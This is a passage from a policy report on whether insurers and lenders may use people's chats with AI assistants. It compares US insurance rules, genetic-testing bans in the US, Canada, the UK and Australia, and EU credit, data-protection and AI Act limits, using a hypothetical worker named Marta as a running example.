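The GM case tested this kind of rule. GM sold data on hundreds of thousands of Californians, but the California Attorney General's Office found that the sales had not raised their premiums, likely because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. GM's privacy policy and the state's privacy law hadn't stopped the sales. The insurance rule protected people who didn't know they needed protection, but it covers only car insurance, so a disability insurer could still use information about Marta's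 back.

Colorado's 2021 law covers more kinds of insurance but is less strict. It applies to outside information that insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting or to draw conclusions about lifestyle, and its examples include social media habits, purchases and location. Chats aren't among the examples, but a fatigue score fits the definition. An insurer may use the score unless it disproportionately harms a protected group, such as people of one race, by more than its connection with claims can justify.

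Colorado's insurance regulator has applied the law in stages, issuing governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extending them to car and health insurers in October 2025. If Black drivers had worse fatigue scores because they worked more night shifts, the insurer would need to show that the difference in scores reflected real differences in claims. If it could, the score would be lawful in Colorado, even though Marta had considered the conversation private.

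New York would make the insurer justify its use of the data and tell Marta more. The state's Department of Financial Services said in July 2024 guidance that insurers should not use outside data or AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show a clear, empirical connection with risk. They should also check whether the data produce disproportionate effects on protected groups and, if so, look for a less discriminatory alternative. When an insurer refuses someone or charges more, its reasons should include the specific source of the information, and it should not withhold that source because of a vendor's trade secrets.

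An insurer that followed this guidance would have to tell Marta that the price reflected a score built from her chats, which few insurers would want to do. But the guidance doesn't forbid the score, and an insurer could challenge it in court because it is the department's interpretation of existing insurance law.

Most states have no specific rule of this kind. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose model bulletin of December 2023 makes insurers responsible for AI systems and data they buy from others. About half the states have adopted it. Under the bulletin, an insurer would have to investigate how the broker produced the fatigue score, but would not have to reject the score just because it came from chats.

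The association's working group on third-party data and models has since been developing a framework under which companies that supply insurers would register with state regulators, who could then examine their products directly. A dozen states also planned to test a common set of questions in 2026 for examining insurers' AI systems and the data behind them. No state appears to have brought a register of suppliers into force. Such a register would expose a broker that openly sold fatigue scores to insurers, but it might miss the research firm whose contract forbids insurance use, because that firm wouldn't consider itself a supplier to insurers.

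### Whether better data makes prices fairer

Car insurers argue that driving data are fairer than the information they would otherwise use. In most states they rely on factors such as age, postcode and credit history, so a careful 19-year-old pays for the crashes of careless ones. Allstate, Progressive and Geico say that monitoring rewards good driving with lower premiums. The complaints about GM probably underrepresent drivers whose premiums fell, because those drivers had no reason to complain and received no notice.

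Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for the consumer data industry, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. According to the FTC's replies (2026), the insurers' association argued that the ban could harm consumers, limit competition in usage-based insurance and burden smaller insurers. The last point is reasonable, since Progressive can afford to build its own tracking app and a small insurer may depend on a shared source of data. The FTC kept the ban and replied that GM owners could still send their driving data directly to an insurer in return for a discount.

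The data industry added that the ban deprived drivers of their rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This argument seems self-serving, but it has some merit, because a driver can see and dispute a record at LexisNexis, while the Act gives far fewer rights over data that an insurer collects itself. That is probably a reason to give people similar rights over both kinds of data, rather than a reason for GM to have continued selling.

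There is good evidence that extra data can predict claims. In a 2007 study of credit-based scores in car insurance, the FTC found that the scores predicted risk, and that more people would pay less with them than would pay more. But Black and Hispanic people were over-represented among those with low scores, and using the scores raised predicted premiums for Black drivers by about 10% on average. A score can therefore be accurate and still shift costs onto poorer people. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let car insurers price on credit history.

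More accurate prices mostly move costs between drivers. Total costs fall only if people crash less, and the best evidence that monitoring helps comes from a study by the economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of a large American insurer's voluntary program. Drivers who joined were about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. This benefit depends on drivers knowing that they are being monitored and what it could cost them. GM's badges may have encouraged some people to brake more gently, but the threat of a higher premium couldn't have, because GM hadn't told them about it.

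The argument is much weaker for chats. A driver who knows an insurer is watching can respond by driving better, which is good for everyone on the road. If Marta knew an insurer was reading her chats, the easiest way to improve her score would be to stop asking about her back, even though it would still hurt just as much.

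## Genetic test results and insurance

Genetic testing raised a similar problem before AI assistants existed. A test can show that a healthy person is likely to develop a disease, which a life insurer would want to know. People who expect an insurer to see the result may decide not to take the test. Several countries have responded by banning insurers from using the results, and these bans are the closest existing model for a rule on conversations with AI assistants.

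### What four countries forbid

*Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* (Dixon, Horton and colleagues, 2024) describes the first three rules in the table, and *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) explains the fourth.

| Country | Form of the rule | Insurance covered | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Law of 2008 | Health | In most states, life, disability and long-term care insurers may use test results |
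| Canada | Law of 2017 | All kinds | Insurers may use family history and diagnosed illness |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary code | Life, critical illness and income protection | Insurers may use family history, tests that confirm an illness, and predictive tests for Huntington's disease on life cover above £500,000 |
| Australia | Law in force since October 2026 | Life, including disability and income protection | Insurers may use diagnosed illness, including a relative's |

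The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) also binds employers, and it counts relatives' illnesses as genetic information. Suppose Marta told the warehouse's assistant that her mother had Huntington's, an inherited and eventually fatal brain disease. The warehouse couldn't lawfully dismiss her for it, however it had found out. A life insurer in most states could still charge her more. Since 2020, Florida has barred life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results.

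Canada's law makes it a crime to demand a genetic test or test result as a condition of selling insurance or any other service. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2020 by five votes to four. The British code is an agreement between the government and the insurers' trade association, so it depends on the industry's cooperation.

Australia first tried self-regulation, with a moratorium that the life insurance industry introduced in 2019. Insurers could still ask for genetic test results when an applicant wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover or A$4,000 a month of income protection. Researchers at Monash University concluded in 2023 that the moratorium was inadequate, and Parliament passed a ban on 1 April 2026. The ban has applied since 8 October, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million (Cueto, 2026, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*). The corporate regulator enforces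 it, and customers can take complaints to the financial ombudsman.

The Australian ban covers more than test results. An insurer can't use the fact that a person or their relative has taken a genetic test, plans to take one or has a doctor's recommendation to take one. It can't ask for this information or offer people an incentive to provide it. It also can't request a kind of record that would include it, which, according to the government's explanatory memorandum, rules out demands for a person's full medical file. Applicants have no duty to mention a test, so an insurer can't later refuse a claim because they didn't mention one.

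An insurer may still use the name of a disease that a doctor has diagnosed, its usual course and the patient's treatment, even if the diagnosis came from a genetic test. It may also use a favourable genetic test result, but only if the customer, their doctor or their agent volunteered it, the customer consented in writing, and using it doesn't leave anyone covered by the policy worse off.

### Whether insurance puts people off testing

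The Australian government justified its ban on the use of adverse genetic test results partly by arguing that fear of losing insurance shouldn't discourage people from tests that save lives (Australian Treasury, *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results*, 2026). It is hard to estimate how many people this fear discourages.

The best evidence comes from an unplanned experiment. *Is uptake of genetic testing for colorectal cancer influenced by knowledge of insurance implications?* (Keogh, van Vliet and colleagues, 2009) followed Australian families with a mutation that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. The researchers had found the mutation during a study and offered participants free counselling and their own results. Until August 2003 their letters didn't mention insurance. They then realized the results could affect it, and began warning people that they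 would have to disclose what they learned when applying for new life, trauma or disability cover. Before the warning, 9 of 47 people (19%) did not get their results, compared with 29 of 59 (49%) after it.

The comparison is limited because the groups were small and not randomly assigned, and more of the earlier group had already had bowel cancer. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds of declining were still about four times as high with the warning, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 12.5 times. The later group also had an extra chance to refuse at the start, which 11 people took. Without them, 18 of the remaining 48 declined, still twice the earlier rate. Declining could harm these people, because regular screening cuts carriers' cancer risk by about 56%.

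Studies that asked people why they declined have found a smaller role for insurance. Robinson (2016) reports on MedSeq, a US trial of whole-genome sequencing that put results in participants' medical records. Of 173 people who refused to take part, 48 (28%) named fear of insurance discrimination as a main reason, and one called such a record a "ticking time bomb". Practical obstacles were more common, at 59%. The same fear also came up with 33% of those who enrolled, so many people took part despite it.

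*Why Patients Decline Genomic Sequencing Studies* (Amendola, Robinson and colleagues, 2018) pooled refusals from several US sequencing projects, including MedSeq, and found that 13% of 1,088 people cited privacy or discrimination and 35% cited logistics. Privacy or discrimination made up 57% of the reasons given at one children's project but was not among the top three at three others.

In ordinary care the effect looks smaller still. Martyn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Patients offered genomic testing for rare disease and cancer*, studied 1,690 patients in Melbourne, of whom 90% accepted a test. Only 74 of those who refused gave reasons, and eight of them mentioned insurance or money. The patients chose between 2016 and 2018, before even the voluntary moratorium, so legal protection can't explain why so few worried. This is probably because most had a suspected or known disease that an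 insurer could already ask about, and they needed an answer. Healthy people have less to gain from a test and could lose more insurance by taking one.

Other evidence is harder to weigh because of who answered. In *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients*, 77% of the counsellors surveyed had known at least one patient to decline testing over life insurance, but that figure would include counsellors who had seen only one such patient in their whole career. *Predispositional genome sequencing in healthy adults* concludes that privacy and insurance concerns didn't deter its participants, but they had all gone ahead with sequencing, so the study left out anyone whom insurance had put off.

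Some people delay testing or avoid looking into insurance because they fear discrimination. Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues (2023), in *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia*, surveyed 367 people who had taken a test or could have one, recruited mostly through patient groups. Of 131 who had never looked into life insurance, 34 said that fear of discrimination had influenced them. One person was postponing a test until new cover was in place. People who do this go uninsured or untested for a while, and a count of refusals would miss them.

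People have some reason to fear that insurers will use genetic test results against them. According to Insurance News, an Australian pension industry body told a Senate committee that about 10% of people who disclosed results had received worse terms or a refusal. Tiller and colleagues describe a 43-year-old woman with a *BRCA2* mutation, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. An insurer refused her death cover without explaining why, although she had had her ovaries removed and went for regular breast scans. Someone with the same mutation who had never taken a test would find it easier to get cover, despite being more likely to die of cancer.

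### A ban that people haven't heard of

The Australian moratorium could reassure only people who knew about it, and just 16% of respondents to Tiller and colleagues' survey had heard of it. Most of that 16% said it had made no difference to their decision about testing.

Americans also misunderstand their law. Lenartz, Scherer and colleagues found in *The persistent lack of knowledge and misunderstanding of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act* that only 16.2% of respondents thought they knew the act well. Of these, 92.6% were wrong or unsure about whether it covers life, disability and long-term care insurance. Respondents also said they were fairly likely to refuse a test over worries about jobs and health insurance, the two areas where the act protects them. In *Primary Care Physician Experiences with Integrated Population-Scale Genetic Testing*, only 4.3% of US primary care doctors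 were very familiar with the act, and a third knew nothing about it.

Even a broad ban doesn't necessarily make people confident that they are protected. *Genetic discrimination in insurance and employment based on personalized risk stratification* surveyed 3,055 women in Ontario and Quebec after Canada's law took effect and found that they had little faith in the legal system to protect them from life insurers. This may be partly because the law's scope is still uncertain.

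### Why insurers want to see the results

Insurers argue that a ban on using genetic test results lets customers know more about their own risk than the company covering them. Suppose 1,000 people each want 100,000 dollars of life insurance for a year. For 900 of them the risk of dying that year is 1%, and for the other 100 it is 5%. The insurer should expect nine deaths in the first group and five in the second, for a total payout of 1.4 million dollars. It has to charge everyone 1,400 dollars to break even, ignoring its own costs.

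Suppose everyone has taken a perfectly accurate test that the insurer can't see. Low-risk customers discover that they are paying 1,400 dollars for cover worth about 1,000, and half of them leave. The insurer expects 4.5 deaths among the remaining 450 and five in the high-risk group, so it has to collect 950,000 dollars from 550 people. The break-even premium rises to about 1,727 dollars. More low-risk customers may then leave, and if all of them did, the 100 high-risk customers would each pay 5,000 dollars. This is called adverse selection, and in the worst case it can destroy the market.

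The price can rise even if nobody leaves. If all 900 low-risk people stayed but each high-risk person bought twice as much cover, the insurer would need to charge the same 1,727 dollars per 100,000 of cover. That is a good reason for the British code to let insurers see Huntington's test results for very large life policies.

The spiral isn't inevitable, because people buy insurance to avoid financial disaster and will usually pay more than their expected loss. The spiral also depends on customers knowing their risk. If nobody had taken the test, everyone would pay 1,400 dollars and the low-risk group would have no reason to leave.

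### What has happened under the bans

People with bad genetic test results buy more insurance. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) cites research showing that carriers of the Huntington's mutation were five times as likely as others to own long-term care insurance. But the mutation affects fewer than one person in 10,000, so these purchases barely change the price for everyone else.

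Insurance markets have held up. Azevedo and colleagues note that critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a listed disease, is growing and doesn't seem to suffer from adverse selection, even though many countries keep genetic data from insurers. Annual reports on the British code suggest that genetic information has affected only a few insurance decisions, according to Dixon and colleagues, though the reports can't include people who legally withheld a bad result. *Should Australia Ban the Use of Genetic Test Results in Life Insurance?* cites independent modelling, including work done in Canada before its law passed, that predicted no significant effect on a reasonably large life insurance market.

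Azevedo and colleagues make a strong case that this calm may not last. Older models mostly considered rare mutations. A newer kind of test, a polygenic index, adds up the tiny effects of a million or more genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of common diseases such as heart disease. The economists used health and genetic records from nearly 500,000 people in the UK Biobank to model a critical illness insurance market in which customers knew their indexes and insurers couldn't use them.

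The researchers found noticeable but mostly tolerable adverse selection with current genetic indexes, and severe adverse selection with the accuracy they expect in future. Among men whom an insurer would charge the same price for prostate cancer cover bought at 35, the cautious forecast gives the man at the 5th percentile of risk a 0.4% chance of the disease by 65, and the man at the 95th a 16.5% chance. In a simplified model of heart disease cover, based on American data, the share of people buying fell from 30% to 21.4% with today's indexes and to zero with future ones.

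These results assume that everyone takes the test. When only 10% did, there was little adverse selection however accurate the index became. So existing bans may have worked well mainly because few people have had such tests. Their record is only weak evidence of what would happen if health services sent everyone their scores, as some plan to.

### A ban for chats

Some chats already fall under these bans, because the laws cover information about genetic testing in any kind of document. If Marta lived in Australia and asked Claude whether to have the breast cancer test her doctor had recommended, a life insurer that obtained the chat couldn't use that question against her. The ban wouldn't cover a question about back pain in her next message.

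A ban on using chats would probably cost insurers less than a ban on using genetic results, because a worry typed into an assistant is weaker evidence than a genetic result. Suppose the insurer of the 1,000 customers reads their chats and flags anyone who sounds ill, catching half of the high-risk people and, by mistake, one in ten of the low-risk. It would flag 140 people, 90 of them wrongly. The break-even premium would be about 2,429 dollars for the flagged group and 1,233 dollars for everyone else.

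Banning the chat-based flag would return everyone to a premium of 1,400 dollars, so each unflagged customer would pay 167 dollars more. Banning a perfect genetic test would raise each low-risk customer's premium by 400 dollars. The chat ban would also spare the 90 healthy people who would be wrongly flagged from paying more than twice what their risk justifies. The flag's error rates are invented, and a more accurate model would make the ban more expensive for unflagged customers.

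More importantly, a ban on using chats needn't hide the facts discussed in them. Australian applicants don't have to mention a genetic test at all, so they can know something about their risk that the insurer doesn't. An insurer that couldn't read Marta's chats could still ask on the application form whether she had had back trouble, and she would have to answer honestly. It would lose only a way of catching people who lie, for example about their drinking. That matters because honest customers pay for other people's lies, but insurers have always faced this problem.

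The ban would be harder to define, however. Genetic laws already struggle to separate a risk from an illness. Dixon and colleagues point out that the British distinction between predictive and diagnostic tests is breaking down as tests cover more of the genome, because the same test may explain one illness and indicate a risk of another. Chats pose a different problem, because almost any fact in them can also exist somewhere else. Marta might paste a letter from her doctor into ChatGPT. A law that protected the contents would stop the insurer from using the letter even when the doctor supplied it with her consent, which would disrupt ordinary underwriting. If the law protected only the chat log, the insurer could get the letter from the doctor.

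The second version seems better, since it leaves Marta's doctor and the application form as the normal sources. But insurers could evade it. One could read in a chat that Marta's back hurt, request her medical records for that reason, and then claim to have relied only on the records. The Australian law partly addresses this problem, because an insurer breaks it by using protected information in underwriting even if the outcome doesn't change. A chat law could work the same way and count the decision to investigate someone as a use of the chat. It would also have to cover scores derived from chats.

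Other parts of the Australian design would also work well for chats. The ban on requesting records that might include genetic information suggests a ban on asking applicants to upload their whole chat history. The rule against incentives matters even more, because if people with reassuring chats uploaded them for a discount, anyone who refused would look like a bad risk. An exception for chats that customers volunteer unprompted would do less damage, though people might still learn that sending them helps.

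A law protecting conversations with AI assistants should also protect the fact that someone asked a question. In 1987 the Association of British Insurers issued guidelines under which insurers asked life insurance applicants whether they had taken an HIV test. According to Dixon and colleagues, this led to fears that having taken a test would itself count against applicants, and that people would avoid testing and spread the virus. Asking an assistant about HIV symptoms could likewise count against someone who is healthy.

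People would probably react differently to insurers using genetic test results than to insurers using chatbot conversations. Those considering a genetic test often receive a consent form that mentions insurance, as MedSeq's did, and make one deliberate choice. Marta makes hundreds of small choices about what to type and sees no such warning, so she might not hold back until a scandal made the news. Separate studies examine whether users already hold back from chatbots for other reasons.

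A ban on using chats would also be harder to enforce. A woman who gives an insurer her test result and is then refused has reason to suspect that the result was the cause, and in Australia she can complain to the ombudsman. Marta wouldn't know that the insurer had her chats. A ban would therefore need to be paired with a requirement that insurers tell customers where the information behind a price came from, much as New York's insurance regulator already advises.

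## European limits on data in credit checks

The genetic laws forbid insurers to use one kind of information. The European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, instead describes the information a lender should rely on for consumer loans and leaves the lender to justify using anything else. This approach can cover chat logs without defining them. But the directive never mentions AI assistants, so lenders and courts will have to work out how its general wording applies to chats.

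### What a lender may look at

The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 that aren't secured on a home. According to the European Parliament's summary, it also covers loans under €200 and "buy now, pay later" offers, which the old rules mostly left out.

Before lending, a company must assess whether the borrower is likely to repay. Article 18 of the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, limits the assessment to accurate, relevant information on the person's "income and expenses and other financial and economic circumstances". The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the size, length and risk of the loan, and the lender must verify it, using independent documents if necessary. The article gives ordinary examples, such as proof of income, savings and existing debts.

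The article excludes what EU law calls special categories of data: health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, and genetic and some biometric data. It has no exception for borrowers who consent. It also states: "Social networks shall not be considered as an external source". The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that the European Union (2023) published with the articles, go further and rule out any "information obtained from social networks".

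Lawmakers had unusual data in mind when they wrote these limits. The European Commission listed alternative sources of data among the concerns behind its proposal, and a Council of the EU paper described lenders' use of automated systems and "non-conventional sources of data" as a new reality.

When software does part of the assessment, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision. The right also covers people the lender approves, so a borrower who accepted an expensive loan could use it, which US credit discrimination law doesn't generally allow.

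The directive also bans one use of data in insurance. Some lenders require borrowers to insure a loan against death or illness. Each country must set a period of at most 15 years from the end of treatment, after which insurers can't use a cancer diagnosis for such a policy.

### Whether an assistant is a social network

The directive doesn't define "social network". Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, describes one as a platform where users connect and communicate with each other, share content and discover other users. Marta's conversation with Claude involves no other users, so on any ordinary reading Claude isn't a social network.

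Some cases are harder to classify. Grok also runs inside X, which is plainly a social network. If somebody posts a ChatGPT conversation on Facebook, it becomes information from a social network. Whether a lender could use the text would then depend on where the lender found it, which seems arbitrary.

A court could extend the exclusion to AI assistants based on its purpose. People use social networks for reasons unrelated to borrowing and reveal a great deal there, and both points apply even more to assistants. But the sentence names only social networks, and lawmakers could have written a broader exclusion. Even social networks are barred only as an "external source", so if Marta handed over her own Instagram posts, a lender could argue that the source was Marta. The recitals support the opposite reading, but they only help to interpret the articles and aren't binding by themselves.

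The clause on necessary, accurate financial information does more to exclude chats. Suppose Marta works in a warehouse near Vienna and a lender has her chats from the spring.

| What the chat contains | How the directive would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Her back pain | Excluded as health data, whether or not she agrees |
| Two credit cards she is behind on | Financial and relevant, but a credit register or bank statement shows the same thing more reliably, so the chat is hard to call necessary |
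| Which bill to skip this month | Arguably relevant, but the lender can't verify whether she skipped one |
| Looking for another job | Possibly an "economic circumstance", though her payslips are better evidence of her income |
| A friend's letter to a debt collector | Not information about Marta's finances at all |

A lender would have its best argument in the third row, because no other record shows that someone is thinking about missing a payment, and the directive calls for lenders to consider a borrower's prospects of repaying. The duty to verify looks like the main obstacle, since no document can confirm what a borrower was thinking.

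A lender's own chatbot raises a different problem. Under the recitals, lenders may use what a customer has told them over a long relationship, and Article 18 accepts internal sources. If Marta told her bank's assistant that she was behind on two credit cards, the bank could probably take that into account. Many people won't notice much difference between the bank's assistant and ChatGPT, especially if the bank's app runs inside ChatGPT.

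### Where the rule is in force

An EU directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws, as the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023) explains. Countries had until 20 November 2025 to pass their consumer credit laws, a year before the laws had to apply. Most missed the deadline, and CNA's *eu infringements against cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23 of the 27 member states as having received a first warning from the European Commission.

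By 1 October 2026, 16 member states still hadn't told the Commission that they had fully transposed the directive. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026) lists Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission gave them two months to act. If they don't, it can take them to the EU's Court of Justice and ask for financial penalties. Only the court can impose these, according to The Portugal Brief's *Brussels Fires Twelve Legal Warnings at Portugal in a Week* (2026).

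By elimination, the other 11 are Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden. Austria has a new Consumer Credit Act, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement in which the country's retail association, the Handelsverband, welcomed the protection against excessive debt but complained about the paperwork. The new framework was due to take effect across the EU on 20 November, and Χαλδούπης (2026), in *Ενισχυμένη προστασία καταναλωτών στα δάνεια*, wrote that it did. But in October, Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that Spanish borrowers didn't have the new guarantees yet.

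The list of 16 somewhat overstates the gap, because a country can be on it for leaving out one detail. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*, a tracker run by a compliance firm, records France as having finished in September 2025.

The delay matters to borrowers because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The Court of Justice settled this in 1994 in the case of Paola Faccini Dori, who had signed up for an English course at Milan's central station and wanted to cancel. An EU directive gave her that right, but she couldn't rely on it against the company because Italy hadn't transposed it. National judges must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as they can, but this helps only if there is a suitable law to interpret. An applicant in a country that hasn't transposed Article 18 therefore depends mostly on the GDPR, which applies throughout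 the EU without national legislation.

### Data protection rules that apply first

The GDPR governs each company that handles the chats, including the provider, any broker and the lender. It also covers insurers and employers, which the credit directive does not cover.

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule forbids a company to reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. To judge compatibility, the company must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the person, and any safeguards. Suppose Marta asks ChatGPT for advice about her credit cards and OpenAI passes her question to a lender. Nearly all of these factors would weigh against the reuse, because she was seeking advice, had no reason to expect a lender to see her question, and could lose money as a result.

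A lender that bought copied chats would need a legal basis for holding them. It would also have to tell Marta within a month that it had them and where they came from, though a lender willing to buy stolen chats might not do so. American law mostly lacks this notice requirement.

Marta's consent could remove the problem of incompatible purposes, but only if it is valid. It must be freely given, and it isn't if she would suffer for refusing. European regulators consider employees' consent rarely valid because few people feel able to refuse their boss. Job applicants are in much the same position. A borrower can go to another lender, so the imbalance of power is usually smaller, but someone who needs money this week may have little choice.

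European law also bans companies from processing health data unless one of a short list of justifications applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, unless one of the justifications applies. Several months of chats with an assistant will almost always contain at least one sensitive item.

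### When the score is the decision

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. They are lawful only if the contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review it. Credit agencies used to argue that these rules barely applied to them, since they only calculate scores and the bank decides.

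The Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, so she took the authority to court.

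The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. In this case a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

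This matters for scores derived from chats. If a broker turned Marta's conversations into a "financial stress" score and banks routinely refused people who scored above 80, the broker would be making automated decisions about her and would have to justify them, whatever it had intended. In the United States, similar claims have been weakest on the question of the seller's intention, as the dispute over Eightfold illustrates.

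An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or judge must see it and weigh the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

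However, the court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the SCHUFA ruling to apply. The ruling may well not cover a bank whose staff read the score alongside payslips and sometimes overrule it. The directive's right to an explanation is broader because it applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person decides.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk. In credit, these are systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those that detect fraud. In insurance, they are systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover only, so car insurance is excluded, and it isn't obvious whether income protection is included. In employment, they include systems that screen applicants, monitor performance, or are used in decisions on promotion and dismissal.

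Companies that make high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Companies that use these systems must, among other duties, tell people that such a system is involved. A maker can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system plays only a minor role in the decision, but not if the system profiles people, as a score built from chats would. None of these duties forbids a lender from using chats as an input, but they would mainly require it to document why it did.

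The rules for these systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Amendments passed this year, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies are supposed to follow. Only one standard had been published by October 2026. Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time.

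The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the Act's ban on social scoring among eight prohibitions that took effect in February 2025. The ban applies to companies as well as governments. An AI system may not rate people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

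The Commission's guidelines on the ban, published the same month, give the example of a life insurer that obtains spending and other financial data from a bank, although the data are irrelevant to whether someone qualifies for life cover. An AI system analyses the data and recommends refusing certain customers or charging them more. The Commission regards this as prohibited. The example would be almost the same if the insurer obtained chats from an AI provider instead.

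The word "unrelated" is hard to apply here. An insurer would say, probably correctly, that a conversation about drinking has a lot to do with life expectancy. Marta would reply that the test in the Act is the context in which the data arose, and that she was asking for private advice. Both sides can cite the guidelines, which place ordinary credit scoring outside the ban when it lawfully uses relevant financial information. They also place outside it car insurance that charges more for dangerous driving recorded by a device, if the increase is proportionate. In both cases, though, the data come from the activity the company is lending against or insuring, which is generally not true of chats. The guidelines aren't binding, and no known ruling applies the ban to a lender or insurer.

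### A lender that asks for the account

Suppose a lender in Vienna offers Marta €5,000 at 12% a year, or at 9% if she connects her ChatGPT account. The GDPR makes this easier in one respect, because it gives people a right to move their data from one company to another, directly where technically feasible. Marta could use this right to send her whole chat history to the lender.

The lender would say that the applicant is free to refuse and take the ordinary rate. The Meta case gives this some support, because the court accepted that a company might, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version of its service without the data collection. Regulators also don't treat every incentive as pressure. But the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, advised in April 2024 that large platforms will mostly fail to get valid consent if they offer only a choice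 between paying and consenting to tracking. A person short of money would also find it hard to pay for privacy.

The standard rate would also soon rise. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 have a 2% chance of defaulting and 200 have a 12% chance. The average is 4%, and the lender sets its rate to cover that. If 600 of the safer applicants connect their accounts and the lender concludes from their chats that they are safe, the average chance of default among the remaining 400 is 7%. The lender raises the standard rate to match, and 200 safe borrowers who only wanted to keep their conversations private pay for other people's risk. The discount has become a penalty for refusing, which makes the consent look much less free.

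Even valid consent wouldn't fix the request's other problems. The log would contain health data, which the directive excludes from the assessment without exception. It would also contain information about people who haven't consented, such as Marta's father and the friend with the debt collector. Most of it would be irrelevant to the loan, so the request would break both Article 18 and the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary.

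A lender might argue that the chats don't enter the creditworthiness assessment if it checks Marta's income in the normal way, decides to lend, and uses the chats only to set her discount. This argument is stronger than it looks, because the directive treats personalized offers separately and requires little more than telling the customer that software has personalized the offer. But if the discount depends on how likely Marta is to repay, the lender is still assessing her creditworthiness. If it depends on how much she would be willing to pay, the lender avoids Article 18 but has to explain why it needs her private conversations to set a price.

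The lender would have a stronger case if the provider sent it only a list of the debts and income Marta had mentioned. That would remove most of the health data and most of the information about third parties. The list would still consist of unverified remarks about facts that her bank statements record properly.

A lender's request for a full log therefore looks unlawful in countries that have written the directive into national law, and its legality is very doubtful elsewhere in the EU. An employer would find it harder than a lender to rely on consent. A life insurer could more easily show that the log was relevant, because insurers have legitimate reasons to ask about health and national laws often let them, though the questions on its application form would usually be enough.

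### People with no credit history

Lenders argue that rules like Article 18 protect people who already have good records at the expense of those who have none. A young person or a recent immigrant may be reliable but have nothing in a credit register, so a cautious lender refuses them or charges them more. Many of these people have phones, online accounts and long histories with an AI assistant.

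There is good evidence that unconventional data can predict repayment. Tobias Berg, Valentin Burg, Ana Gombović and Manju Puri studied more than 250,000 purchases on credit from a German online furniture shop. They predicted defaults using only simple traces that customers left on the website, such as device type, email provider, time of day and typing errors in the email address. Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, predictions from the traces ranked the defaulter as riskier 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the credit agency's score and 50% for chance. Combining the traces with the score raised this to 73.6%. For customers with no agency score, the traces were just as accurate, at 72.2%.

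Few of these traces would obviously pass the directive's test, since the make of someone's phone isn't information about their income and expenses, even if it allows a fair guess at them. The directive has therefore probably made credit checks in Europe somewhat less accurate, and this hurts some of the people lenders say they want to help.

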